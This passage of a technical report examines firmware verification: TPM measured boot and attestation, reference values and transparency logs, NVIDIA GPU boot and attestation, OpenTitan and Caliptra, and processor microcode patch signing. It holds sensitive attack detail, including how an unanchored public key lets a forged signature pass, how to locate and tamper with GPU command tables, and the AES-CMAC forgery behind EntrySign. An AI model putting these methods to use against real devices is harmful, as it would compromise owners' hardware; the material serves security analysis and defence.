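A verifier with rebuilt digests doesn't need the log to check which stages ran. A rebuilder compiles the three stages from source, obtains r₁, r₂ and r₃, and computes the register value they should produce. If the quote contains that value, the router started exactly those three stages in that order. If it doesn't, the log helps find the fault. For example, if m₁ and m₃ match the rebuild but m₂ doesn't, the boot loader is the stage to examine.

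A real PC spreads its measurements over several registers so that an update to one component doesn't disturb the others. By convention, even-numbered registers mostly cover code, and odd-numbered ones cover its settings. The early stages run in a fixed order and give one predictable value. The operating system may then measure thousands of files in an order that changes from one start to the next, in which case the verifier has to work through the log. Intel also recommends using the log because a policy can then require one entry to show, for example, that secure boot is on, without fixing the whole register to a value that the next update would change.

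### Tracing the attestation key to the manufacturer

A verifier can't trust a quote without knowing whose key signed it, because an attacker could create a key on a laptop and sign P₃ with it. In the scheme that Fedorkow and colleagues describe, the manufacturer puts two private keys in each device's TPM, and they never leave the chip. One proves the device's identity, and the other, the attestation key, signs quotes. Each key has a certificate from the manufacturer that contains the device's serial number.

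1. The verifier opens a secure connection, and the router uses its identity key to sign a random challenge.
2. The verifier follows the identity certificate, through any certificates in between, to the manufacturer's root certificate, which it already holds.
3. It checks the quote with the public key in the attestation certificate, and follows that certificate to the same manufacturer.
4. It confirms that both certificates have the same serial number.

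Without step 4, a hacked router could pass off a quote from a healthy router of the same model as its own. The keys are separate because the identity key signs whatever challenge it receives, so an attacker could use it to sign an invented quote. The TPM uses the attestation key only for quotes it has made itself.

All of this depends on the manufacturer's signature. An owner who doesn't want to rely on it can inspect a new device in a secure place and install their own keys, but they still have to trust the TPM's manufacturer.

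### Where the reference values come from

The manufacturer usually supplies the reference values as well, in a signed manifest that may come on the device itself. This is convenient for the operator but doesn't protect against a special build, because a manufacturer that signs an altered image can also sign a matching manifest. Reference values from rebuilders or a public log don't have this weakness.

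A transparency log typically holds the digest of a whole image, while measured boot records digests of its parts. coreboot's *Measured Boot* specifies that coreboot measures each file in the image as stored, before decompression and without the file's header. Data that changes from one boot to the next goes into a separate TPM register, so that the register for code stays predictable. The digest of the complete coreboot image therefore won't match any value a TPM reports. A rebuilder also has to publish the digests of the individual files, or give verifiers the image and a program that computes the register value.

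Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, studied 115 deployments of programs that run in trusted execution environments, the isolated areas inside a processor that attested builds also use. Customers are supposed to compare a program's attested measurement with its source code, but the researchers could do this for only ten deployments (9%). For 88 deployments, the developers had left the source, a reference measurement, or both unpublished. Of the other 27, the researchers could rebuild seven from public instructions and three more with the developers' help.

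Most of the failures had ordinary causes. One project's measurement depended on a build path that its documentation left out. Gramine's official release was built on Debian 11, although its documentation named Ubuntu 22.04. Two other products created a new certificate during every build and included it in the measured code, so no two builds could match. Among the 84 non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools such as Nix or Bazel, which pin every input, were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable build system. Ten of the 12 developers the researchers interviewed said they didn't consider or prioritise reproducibility. The sample consists mainly of programs for Intel's older SGX system, and firmware developers may behave differently, but the sampled developers' products depend on somebody checking the measurement.

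If two routers check each other and each one's image contains the expected digest of the other's, neither image can be finished first. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) avoids this by having each program compute the other's reference values, which requires a reproducible build. A demonstration on Amazon's cloud produced the right values but did not include the complete attestation exchange.

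### What a matching measurement leaves out

Even a perfect match between a quote and rebuilt digests covers less than the whole device.

No earlier code measures the ROM code that takes the first measurement. Suppose Acme's ROM contained a hidden instruction that, on the device with one particular serial number, extended the register with the digest of the published firmware and then ran different firmware. P₃ would still be correct, and every comparison would pass. Fedorkow and colleagues say that the verifier must assume the first measurement is right, and that the TPM's supplier can't guarantee it.

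The Linux kernel reads a line of options when it starts, and *Kettle* points out that these settings can alter security features or choose which program runs first without changing the kernel's digest. Kettle's developers therefore measure the options too. If a device doesn't measure them, or the verifier ignores the registers for settings because they differ between customers, an attacker can turn off a protection and still pass verification.

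Other processors on the board run their own firmware. On a PC, the TPM's register 2 covers start-up drivers that the main processor loads from an add-in card, but not the program that the card's own processor runs. A network card with malicious firmware could copy traffic even if every register in the server's quote matched its expected value. Each such chip needs its own measurement. NVIDIA's GPUs, for example, have a separate boot chain and attestation. The main processor's microcode, which the maker can patch, must also be handled separately.

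An attacker can also alter code after the measurement. If someone uses a flaw in the router's web interface to change the kernel in memory a week after start-up, nothing extends the register. A verifier that asks for a fresh quote the next day gets one with a new random number, a valid signature and the same P₃. Linux can record programs as they start, which catches a new malicious program but not a change to one already running. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous memory checks outside their scheme because they are a much larger problem.

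Even an accurate measurement doesn't protect a device if the verifier still accepts old, vulnerable firmware. A release from 2023 with a known flaw has a valid signature, a log entry and a genuine reference value, so it passes unless the verifier removes that value once the fix is out. Old firmware can do wider damage if it runs on the processor that signs the reports. AMD's server processors derive a different signing key for each firmware version so that an old version can't sign as a newer one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that attackers who exploited outdated firmware on one generation of these processors could get around this and forge reports for up-to-date versions.

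### When the owner has the machine

TEE.fail extracts attestation keys through a device attached to a server's memory. It was one of three attacks published in 2025 that need physical access, along with Wiretap and Battering RAM. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's systems are exposed because they hold the attestation key in main memory, where such attacks can read it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the TEE.fail researchers forged a report with meaningless measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

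Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for the same reason. AMD did release fixes in December 2025 for another flaw that needs physical access, though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that flaw outside the threat model too. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a thorough fix, which would require new memory-encryption hardware inside the processor.

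The companies' position is reasonable for customers who rent a server in a guarded data centre and worry about remote attacks by hackers or a dishonest administrator. It fails when the server's owner is the one being checked, as when a firmware maker runs attested builds on its own servers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) attributes this gap to the attestation report, which contains no evidence that the machine's location prevents physical attacks.

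Recent proposals try to supply that evidence. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation issues a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor it manages. The verifier does the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the report matches one in a certificate, which adds about five milliseconds on Intel's systems. An attacker who extracts a key at home can forge a report, but the key belongs to a chip that the organisation never certified. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. Both let a customer distinguish a cloud company's server from one run by a stranger.

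They don't help if the cloud company is the suspect, because it would be certifying its own machines. Sakurai explicitly excludes that case. TPMs have a similar limit. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that moving a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device may make the counterfeit indistinguishable from the real device, and they advise owners to protect the device physically. An owner who wants to cheat will not follow that advice. A report from such an owner's machine is therefore good evidence about remote intruders but weak evidence about the owner, unless someone else controls access to the hardware.

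### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two projects have published designs for the root of trust, the part that every measurement depends on. OpenTitan is a complete security chip. Its community, supported by the non-profit company lowRISC, publishes the hardware design, ROM source, tests and documentation, so a buyer can get the chip from a supplier or have it manufactured. OpenTitan's *ROM* explains that the first-stage code is in ROM, which can't be changed after the chip is made. That code checks a second stage, stored in flash memory so that the maker can update it.

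The chipmaker Nuvoton began producing OpenTitan chips in February 2025. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that Chromebooks on sale contained the chips and that Google expected to use them in its data centres later that year. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow* lists two versions of the Dell Chromebook 11 as the first models.

Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into processors, GPUs and network chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* lists the specification, silicon logic, ROM and firmware as the published parts. Each chip's fuses, which are one-time switches, hold a secret and a hash of the maker's public keys. Caliptra's ROM derives an identity key from the secret, then further keys for each layer of firmware. Each layer's key depends on that layer's digest, and the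 layer below signs a certificate for the key. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key and a certificate that shows the altered digest.

Version 2.1 of the Caliptra hardware design came out in October 2025. Less is public about where Caliptra ships. The market analyst ABI Research writes that cloud infrastructure uses it but doesn't name a chip.

It is unconfirmed whether outsiders can reproduce the ROM and firmware of either design. Google describes OpenTitan chips as "independently verifiable", but it bases this on an open design, thorough documentation and more than 40,000 tests a night, not a matching rebuild. CHIPS Alliance links its ROM specification to an exact source commit, which a rebuilder would need, but that doesn't show that repeated builds produce identical output. Even a successful ROM rebuild only gives the bytes that the factory should have put into the chip. An owner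 still has to compare them with the bytes that are there, and if the chip itself reports those bytes, the owner has to trust its report.

The circuits are harder to check than the ROM. Engineers use software to turn the published design into a network of logic gates, then into a physical layout, then into the masks used to print it on silicon. The tools are mostly commercial, and factories keep their process data secret. Two factories would produce different chips from the same source, and a finished chip has no digest to compare. A laboratory can cut a chip open and photograph its layers, but this destroys the sample and doesn't prove that the next chip is the same. Testing would probably miss a planted circuit that responds only to one rare input.

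Outside reviews reduce the risk of honest mistakes. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, worked with the OpenTitan design teams and tested engineering samples and production chips against strong attacks. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says that the work led to several improvements for future versions. The tests examined how well the chips resist attack, not whether a given chip contains only what the source describes. For Caliptra, the security company NCC Group (2023) aimed to check, among other things, that nobody could bypass the firmware check or silently drop a measurement.

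Caliptra also depends on the chip around it. In the design described by CHIPS Alliance (2025), the larger chip's own root of trust sends measurements to Caliptra, which then attests to them. If a chipmaker's closed start-up code sends the wrong digest for its firmware, Caliptra will sign the wrong digest.

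## GPU and other accelerator firmware

An accelerator is a chip built for parallel computation, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU, and companies use thousands of them at once to train and run AI models. Each accelerator contains several small processors that run their own firmware. The server's measured boot doesn't record this firmware, and makers publish little of its source code. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are a good test of the techniques described earlier, because outside researchers have worked out much of how they boot and NVIDIA already runs an attestation service for them.

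### Open and closed parts of an NVIDIA GPU

Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and their Blackwell successors depend on a driver and the CUDA libraries, which run on the server's main processor. The rest of their code runs on control processors inside the GPU, which prepare the chip for work and manage it.

| Component | Task | Source code | Where the binary is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts the GPU's own chain of checks | Closed | Fixed in the chip |
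| FSP firmware | Checks the code that the driver sends | Closed | In flash memory on the board |
| VBIOS | Holds start-up code and signed programs for several control processors | Closed | In memory on the board |
| First Mutable Code (FMC) | Checks and loads the GSP firmware | Closed | Inside the driver's source code, already compiled |
| Firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP) | Initialises and manages the GPU | Closed | In files that come with the driver |
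| Firmware of the Secure Processor (SEC2) | Decrypts and checks data sent to the GPU in confidential computing | Closed | Not public |
| Kernel driver | Connects the operating system to the GPU | Open | In the driver package, or the user's own build |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | Let programs use the GPU | Closed | In NVIDIA's software packages |

According to NVIDIA's driver documentation, the open version of the kernel driver is required for Blackwell and later GPUs and for confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware hides a customer's data from the company that runs the server. Anyone can read and compile the open driver's source.

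However, NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* explains that the GSP now handles initialisation and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the main processor. All NVIDIA GPUs since the Turing generation of 2018 use this firmware by default. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that when NVIDIA added 62 MB of GSP binaries to the firmware collection that Linux distributions ship, it described its proprietary driver as split between the main processor and the GSP. The source of the GSP part remains closed.

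*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that the open driver's source tree includes the FMC as a closed, prebuilt binary. Compiling the driver is therefore another case of m = B(S, b, E, I), with the FMC as the blob b.

Outsiders know the layout of the VBIOS mainly from driver developers. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* page describes it as a series of images joined end to end, which code in the GPU's boot ROM reads before the driver loads. Another page, *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, describes a program inside the VBIOS that checks and loads firmware for other control processors. Developers pieced that page together from public drivers and documents, and it is current only up to Ampere, the data-centre generation before Hopper.

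### How a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts

On some boards, a separate security chip starts before the GPU. An NVIDIA engineer explained in the company's developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* that this chip controls the board's flash memory and all updates to it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the exchange between the driver and the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 follow-up paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, adds details from their own observations. Together, these sources give the following sequence.

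1. The external security chip, if the board has one, checks the FSP's firmware and loads it.
2. The FSP starts from its boot ROM, which checks the same firmware again.
3. The driver on the server reads a register repeatedly until it shows that the FSP is ready.
4. The driver puts the FMC in the server's memory. It then sends the FSP a message with the FMC's address, its SHA-384 digest, a signature and the public key for checking that signature.
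5. The FSP copies the FMC, verifies the signature and starts the FMC on the GSP.
6. The FMC copies the GSP firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.
7. The GSP checks and starts SEC2. This happens inside the chip, and NVIDIA hasn't published the details.

On Ampere GPUs, the driver had to extract the signed FWSEC program from the VBIOS and run it on the GSP. It also had to start a separate loader on SEC2, whose boot ROM checked the loader before the loader checked the GSP firmware. The current design replaces these steps with a single message. But Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that a Blackwell GPU can also start the GSP through SEC2, so some Blackwell GPUs may not use the single-message design.

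The public description leaves out the step on which the signature check depends. The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, from a driver that an attacker may control. Suppose the attacker writes a malicious FMC, f′, creates a new key pair with private key d′ and public key p′, and computes σ′ = Sign(d′, SHA-384(f′)). The attacker then sends all of this to the FSP, and the check

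Verify(p′, SHA-384(f′), σ′)

succeeds. To refuse the image, the FSP must also confirm that p′ is NVIDIA's key, for example by comparing its digest with a value in the boot ROM or the chip's fuses.

The FSP very probably does this, because secure boot would be pointless otherwise. For the later step in which the GSP checks SEC2, Gu and colleagues could only speculate that NVIDIA's public key is in the hardware or in memory written once at the factory. An owner could partly test the FSP by putting a self-signed FMC into the open driver and seeing whether the GPU refuses it. A refusal would show only that the chip rejects that one key, not how many keys it accepts, who holds them, or whether NVIDIA can revoke a stolen one.

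### What the GPU's report covers

NVIDIA's GPUs also sign reports of their measurements, so a customer can learn which approved firmware is running. The customer runs a verifier inside a confidential virtual machine, which the main processor isolates from the server's operator. Gu and colleagues traced this process on an H100.

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver can't substitute another.
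2. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests the report, which contains 64 records. Each holds the digest of a piece of firmware or of some configuration.
4. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads the matching reference values from NVIDIA.
5. It compares the two sets of digests.
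6. If they match, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and send it work.

The GPU signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret in its fuses and from measurements of its firmware. As with Caliptra, altering the firmware should therefore change the key.

The "driver" part of the reference values doesn't cover the kernel driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a developer asked why attestation still passed after they had compiled and loaded a modified driver. The reply was that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads into it. The driver itself runs on the main processor, so the attestation of the virtual machine has to cover it. The driver holds the encryption keys for everything that passes between the virtual machine and the GPU, so a customer who checks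 only the GPU's report could be using a driver that leaks those keys.

The same developer asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU. Nobody answered, and the thread closed after 14 days. Without an answer, an outsider can hash the GSP firmware file but can't tell which of the report's 64 records should correspond to it, or whether the GPU hashes the file in the same form.

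### Whose reference values they are

NVIDIA generates the expected digests as part of its driver and VBIOS builds, then signs and hosts them, according to the *Introduction* to its reference-value service. The digests cover hardware configuration, firmware, hardware state during start-up and some settings that can change while the GPU runs.

A match therefore shows that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA approved. It does not show what source code that firmware was built from, and NVIDIA's build system would compute matching values even if intruders had altered the firmware during compilation.

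Using another company's verifier doesn't change this. Intel's attestation service covers a server's processor and GPU together, but it passes the GPU's evidence to an NVIDIA service, which compares it with NVIDIA's own values.

NVIDIA, or a government with power over it, could also sign an altered GSP firmware for one customer and have the service supply matching reference values only to that customer's verifier. According to its privacy notice, NVIDIA collects the requester's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, so it could tell customers apart. There is no evidence that NVIDIA has targeted a customer this way, although Chinese regulators questioned the company in 2025 about alleged hidden functions in its H20 chip.

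A mismatch is also hard to interpret. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by programming fuses to permanently disable a faulty memory channel. Because the attestation report includes the fuses, repaired GPUs failed attestation under several older driver versions. NVIDIA advised customers to upgrade to version 550.127.05 or later and told them that such a failure was not a security problem. That was probably true, but customers had no independent way to confirm it.

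### Settings that change without an update

Identical firmware can behave differently on two GPUs because their settings can differ. The FSP accepts requests to read or change these settings, which NVIDIA calls knobs, without a firmware update. According to the Linux kernel documentation, they include settings for memory error correction, links between GPUs, the sharing of one GPU among several virtual machines, and confidential computing itself. Each knob has an active value, which applies until the next restart, and a persistent value, which is stored on the board and applies from then on.

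An operator could therefore turn off a protection while every firmware digest stays the same. NVIDIA's list of measured items includes configuration and changeable states, so the report should reveal at least some of these changes. But the public list gives only categories, so a customer can't tell from it whether a particular setting affects the result. A verifier would need an agreed value for every setting that matters as well as a digest for every piece of firmware, much as a PC's verifier needs the registers that record settings.

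### Studying closed firmware from outside

Gu and colleagues couldn't read the GPU's firmware, so they studied its behavior. They added code to the open kernel driver to record the messages it exchanged with the GPU. CUDA is closed, but it calls OpenSSL, a public encryption library, so they loaded a modified copy of OpenSSL that recorded the keys CUDA used. They compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, a white paper and a conference talk.

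One experiment tested the barrier that confidential computing puts around the GPU's control registers, which the server's operator could otherwise read and change. A program tried to read the whole 16 MB register space in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations (0.02%) still returned something else. A zero might mean that the register is protected or that no register exists there. The researchers asked NVIDIA what the 1,042 visible locations do.

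They also found that the mode protects large transfers of data better than the information around them. The driver and the GSP exchange encrypted commands through memory that the server's operator can read. The table of addresses that locates these commands is not encrypted, and its first entry is the table's own address. An attacker can therefore find the table by scanning memory in steps of 4,096 bytes for a location that contains its own address. The attacker can then see when the driver sends commands and infer the type of the longer ones. The attacker might also repeat, reorder or drop some commands by changing the markers that show which command comes next.

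The time a transfer took also leaked information about its size. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took roughly the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Separately, the signals sent to the driver when SEC2 finishes erasing memory were unprotected, because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. An attacker on the server could alter them.

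The researchers reported all of this to NVIDIA. Their results matter most to customers who want to hide their work from a cloud company. The results don't show whether the firmware matches its source. The method captures only what passes between the driver and the GPU, so a recording of ordinary traffic would miss a function in the GSP firmware that stayed inactive until it received one rare command.

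Sources disagreed about which component signs attestation reports. NVIDIA's patents assign the task to SEC2, its conference talk assigns it to the FSP, and the engineer on the forum said that an isolated part of the GSP does it. The difference matters to anyone trying to judge which firmware an attacker would have to subvert to forge a report, although Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 doesn't matter for security, since users have to trust both. When another user asked how SEC2 and the GPU's copy engine worked, the reply in *About CE and SEC2* was "we do not document these further".

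### Logging, rebuilding and the options between them

The techniques differ in how much a maker has to disclose before they work.

| Technique | What NVIDIA has to release | Situation for its GPU firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and secure boot | Nothing | In use |
| Measured boot with attestation | Reference values | In use, with NVIDIA's own values |
| Transparency log | Digests | A public list of reference values, but not a log |
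| Attested build | Digest of the source and evidence from the build | No known use |
| Rebuild by reviewers under confidentiality | Source and build tools, to the reviewers | No known use |
| Public rebuild | Source and build tools, to everyone | Possible for the kernel driver only |

A vendor can log firmware without publishing its source code, but there doesn't appear to be a transparency log of GPU firmware. NVIDIA's reference-value service is the nearest substitute. An IETF wiki page from 2025 shows how anyone can request the full list of entries, which have names such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, and then download the signed values for each one. The list also covers network cards and switches. This is more than most firmware makers offer, but the service lacks the properties of a log because NVIDIA provides no consistency proofs and no witnesses countersign the list. Each entry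 has a "last updated" date, so the service allows entries to be replaced, and two customers can't tell whether they received the same values.

Signatures alone don't show that everyone received the same file, because NVIDIA can sign two different files for one version. The signing keys also stay valid for years. The certificate for one network card's reference values runs from January 2025 to the end of 2039, and anyone who copied its key could sign false values until NVIDIA noticed and revoked the certificate.

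Outsiders could improve the service without NVIDIA's help by running monitors in several countries. The monitors could download every entry each day, record the digests in a witnessed log and compare what they received. They would detect any entry that changed and any version with two sets of values. They would still miss values that NVIDIA sent only to one target, because the target's request would not pass through a monitor.

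Customers could close that gap themselves, because the verifier runs in their own virtual machines and NVIDIA publishes its source. They could modify it to accept reference values only with an inclusion proof and enough cosignatures, and otherwise refuse to switch the GPU to its ready state. A special build would then either appear in the log or fail on their servers. This needs no change to the GPU's boot ROM, so it would be much easier to adopt than a log check inside the chip. It would protect only customers who use confidential computing and run the modified verifier.

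A transparency log would list the firmware NVIDIA approved but give no evidence about its source code. A rebuild would provide that evidence, but it would require the source code and compilers for the FSP firmware, the FMC, the GSP firmware, SEC2 and the VBIOS. Rebuilding just one of them would still be useful, and the GSP firmware is the natural place to start because its binary is already public and it does much of the work the driver used to do.

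NVIDIA could offer an attested build of its GSP firmware without publishing the source. It would compile the firmware inside a protected area of a server processor and release the hardware's signed statement about the build. Customers would still need someone they trust to have read the source.

Independent reviewers could both read the source and repeat the build. Under the S.A.F.E. programme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, approved security companies review firmware in confidence. According to NCC Group, one of these companies, a review starts with a threat model, which describes the attacks the device should withstand, and ends with a published short report. Later reviews can cover only what has changed. IOActive (2026), another reviewer, gives the device maker a confidential full report and digitally signs the short one before publication. Its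 most demanding level of review includes attempts to extract secrets by measuring the chip or disturbing its operation, ideally alongside a review of the hardware design.

It is unclear whether the reviewers also compile the source. If a reviewer reads the source but copies the binary's digest from the maker, malware like SUNSPOT on the maker's build server would go unnoticed. If the reviewer builds the firmware from that source on separate machines and compares the result with the shipped file, customers get evidence that the binary came from the reviewed source without seeing the source themselves. They still have to trust the reviewer, whom the maker pays, so two reviewers from different countries would be better than one.

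Reviews also take time, and NVIDIA releases drivers, with new GSP firmware, several times a year. A customer who insisted on reviewed firmware would have to wait for each review or run an older version in the meantime. Logging a release takes almost no time by comparison, so NVIDIA could log every release and have reviewers rebuild only some, provided it doesn't know in advance which ones they will choose.

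### AMD, Google and Tenstorrent

| Maker | Firmware source | Can outsiders obtain the shipped image? | Can outsiders reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Closed | Partly, including the GSP firmware and FMC | No |
| AMD (Instinct) | Closed for the main firmware | Largely, since AMD distributes binaries with its Linux driver | No |
| Google (TPU) | Closed | Not as a rule | No |
| Tenstorrent | Published for some products | Yes | Possible in principle, but no confirmed match |

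Like NVIDIA's GPUs, AMD's Instinct accelerators have an open Linux driver and firmware that comes as binaries. AMD was early to accept outside review. When Microsoft announced several companies' support for S.A.F.E., it called AMD one of the first to try publishing a short audit report, for its MI300X. Microsoft presented such reviews as a complement to Caliptra, since an attested digest is more useful if someone has examined the firmware it identifies.

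Firmware still needs updates after a published review. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) lists three flaws in the MI300X's Satellite Management Controller, one of high severity, that could stop the device from working or corrupt data. One flaw could let an attacker with sufficient privileges crash services by sending commands with certain special characters. It isn't known whether the earlier review covered this controller.

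Google designs the TPU and mostly rents it to customers in its own data centres, so a typical customer has no flash chip to read and no firmware file to hash. Google also builds, signs and installs the firmware and operates the machine, so no second company has records to compare with Google's. Attestation from the server would help only if customers could check the measurements against a record that Google can't quietly change. Google already logs Pixel factory images without publishing all their source, and it could do the same for TPU firmware. Its OpenTitan chips would make a server's root of trust easier to inspect, but not the firmware that runs on the TPU itself.

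Tenstorrent, a smaller maker of AI accelerators, comes closest to letting outsiders verify its firmware by rebuilding it. It has published source for the firmware that manages its Blackhole cards, along with its driver and programming software. A rebuilder could take the source for one release, build it with the compiler Tenstorrent used, and compare the result with the distributed image. It is unconfirmed whether anyone outside the company has done this and got the same bytes.

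Even a matching image would not verify the card itself unless the owner also read its flash memory or got a signed measurement from it. NVIDIA, by contrast, has a working system for reporting what the GPU runs but no public source code to compare it with.

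## Processor microcode

A server's main processor also contains code that its maker can patch. The processor translates each program instruction into smaller steps called micro-operations. Its circuits translate simple instructions directly, but complex ones need more steps, as many as 138 on one recent Intel design, according to *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (Mosier, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025). Each core stores these longer sequences, called microcode, in read-only memory.

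GPU driver documents use "ucode" for the firmware of control processors inside a GPU, such as the GSP and SEC2. AMD's bulletins also use "uCode" for processor microcode, so readers have to check which chip a document covers. The GPU control processors run ordinary firmware, whereas processor microcode determines what the main processor's instructions do. Every program on the machine therefore depends on this microcode, including any program that checks digests.

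### Loading a patch at every start

Microcode in read-only memory cannot be changed, so processor makers add a small writable memory for patches. *CustomProcessingUnit*, by Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, gives the sizes for Goldmont, a low-power Intel design. Its read-only memory holds 7,936 groups of three micro-operations, and its patch memory holds 128 such groups. A patch also sets up to 64 match registers, each holding an address in the read-only memory. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it continues in the patch memory instead. Intel can therefore repair a faulty instruction by replacing only some of its micro-operations.

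The patch memory loses its contents when the processor resets, so software has to load the patch again at every start. The BIOS, the start-up firmware on the main board, usually does this first. The operating system can then load a newer patch, which helps because people rarely update their BIOS. In an example from Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a BIOS loads microcode revision 0x0A0011DB on an AMD server processor, and Linux then replaces it with 0x0A0011DE.

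### An Intel update file

Intel doesn't document how its processors check an update. Borrello and colleagues worked it out for Goldmont by deliberately corrupting an update one byte at a time. They looked for the corruption that took longest to fail, since that attempt had got furthest through the checks, and then traced the microcode that ran. The file has these parts, in this order:

| Part | Length | Purpose |
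|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Short | Gives the revision number, release date, length and processor model |
| Nonce | 32 bytes | Makes the encryption different for each update |
| RSA public key | 260 bytes | Lets the processor check the signature |
| Signature | 256 bytes | Shows that Intel approved the patch |
| Patch | Up to 256 KB for the whole update | Holds the new microcode, encrypted |

When software asks the processor to load the file, the processor takes the following steps.

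1. It copies the file into a protected memory area that other software can't read.
2. It checks that the update is for this processor model and that its security version is no lower than that of the current patch.
3. It computes the SHA-256 digest of the main part of the public key and compares it with a value fixed in the chip.
4. It combines the nonce with a 16-byte secret, also fixed in the chip, to make a decryption key, and decrypts the patch.
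5. It computes the SHA-256 digest of the decrypted patch and its metadata, and checks the signature on that digest.
6. It writes the patch into the patch memory and sets the match registers.

Step 3 stops an attacker from supplying a different public key and a matching signature. The FSP in an NVIDIA GPU needs the same safeguard.

### What outsiders can read

AMD's K8 and K10 processors accepted microcode patches that AMD had encoded in its own format but not encrypted or signed (argp, 2017, *Paper notes*). Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues studied these older chips in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* because newer ones protect their updates.

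In 2020 Mark Ermolov, Maxim Goryachy and Dmitry Sklyarov got past that protection on Goldmont. They exploited a flaw in Intel's Management Engine, a separate control processor, to switch on a debugging mode meant only for Intel. This let them copy the microcode out of the chip and find the secret used in step 4. They published tools that decrypt updates for Goldmont and its successor, Goldmont Plus.

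The tools can't make a new update that an ordinary processor would accept, because the private signing key never leaves Intel. The decryption secret, however, must be in every chip, so extracting it from one chip reveals it for the whole design.

Borrello and colleagues also looked for a way around the signature. They mapped another component's registers over the protected memory area, which leaked fragments of the decrypted patch. They could also corrupt the digest calculation in step 5, but this broke the public-key check in step 3 as well, so the processor rejected the update. They found only a minor weakness, the use of a cache to hold the patch during decryption, and couldn't exploit it. On processors in the debugging mode, they could change the microcode freely, and they made the random-number instruction return "Hello World!".

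Being able to read microcode has helped researchers find flaws in it. Mosier and colleagues studied how Goldmont handles branches in microcode. The processor guesses which path a branch will take, and after a wrong guess it can briefly run later instructions on data they should not see. The researchers found two new vulnerabilities of this kind, one of which leaks an internal buffer that no software should be able to read at any privilege level. They told Intel in June 2024, and by January 2025 Intel had not released a microcode update in response. They knew of no other Intel design whose microcode was public, so on newer chips they had to infer the microcode's behaviour from performance counters.

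### EntrySign

In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that they could make its Zen processors accept microcode patches AMD had not signed. They called the flaw EntrySign.

AMD's check resembles Intel's. The update carries a public key, and the processor compares a short fingerprint of that key with a stored value. It then computes a fingerprint of the patch and checks the signature on it. Intel uses SHA-256 for both fingerprints, but AMD used AES-CMAC, a message authentication code. Such a code lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes to their messages made by anyone without the key, but it doesn't protect against someone who has it.

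For a message of three 16-byte blocks, M₁ to M₃, the code T is

C₁ = E(M₁)

C₂ = E(C₁ ⊕ M₂)

T = E(C₂ ⊕ M₃ ⊕ L)

where E is encryption with the shared key, ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and L is a constant that anyone with the key can compute. Suppose an attacker with the key wants a message with new blocks M₁′ and M₃′ but the same T. With D for decryption, the attacker works forwards from the start and backwards from T, and chooses the middle block to join the two:

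C₁′ = E(M₁′)

C₂′ = D(T) ⊕ M₃′ ⊕ L

M₂′ = D(C₂′) ⊕ C₁′

This takes a few encryptions and always succeeds. Nobody knows a practical way to do the same with SHA-256, because it has no key and nobody can run it backwards. An AMD patch is much longer, but the attacker needs only one spare block for the correction. A malicious patch can therefore have the same fingerprint, and so the same valid signature, as a genuine one.

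The researchers could also forge a public key with the same fingerprint as AMD's. The correction leaves 16 bytes of the forged key outside the attacker's control, so the attacker has to try many candidates until they can factor one. The factors give them the matching private key, which lets them sign whatever they like.

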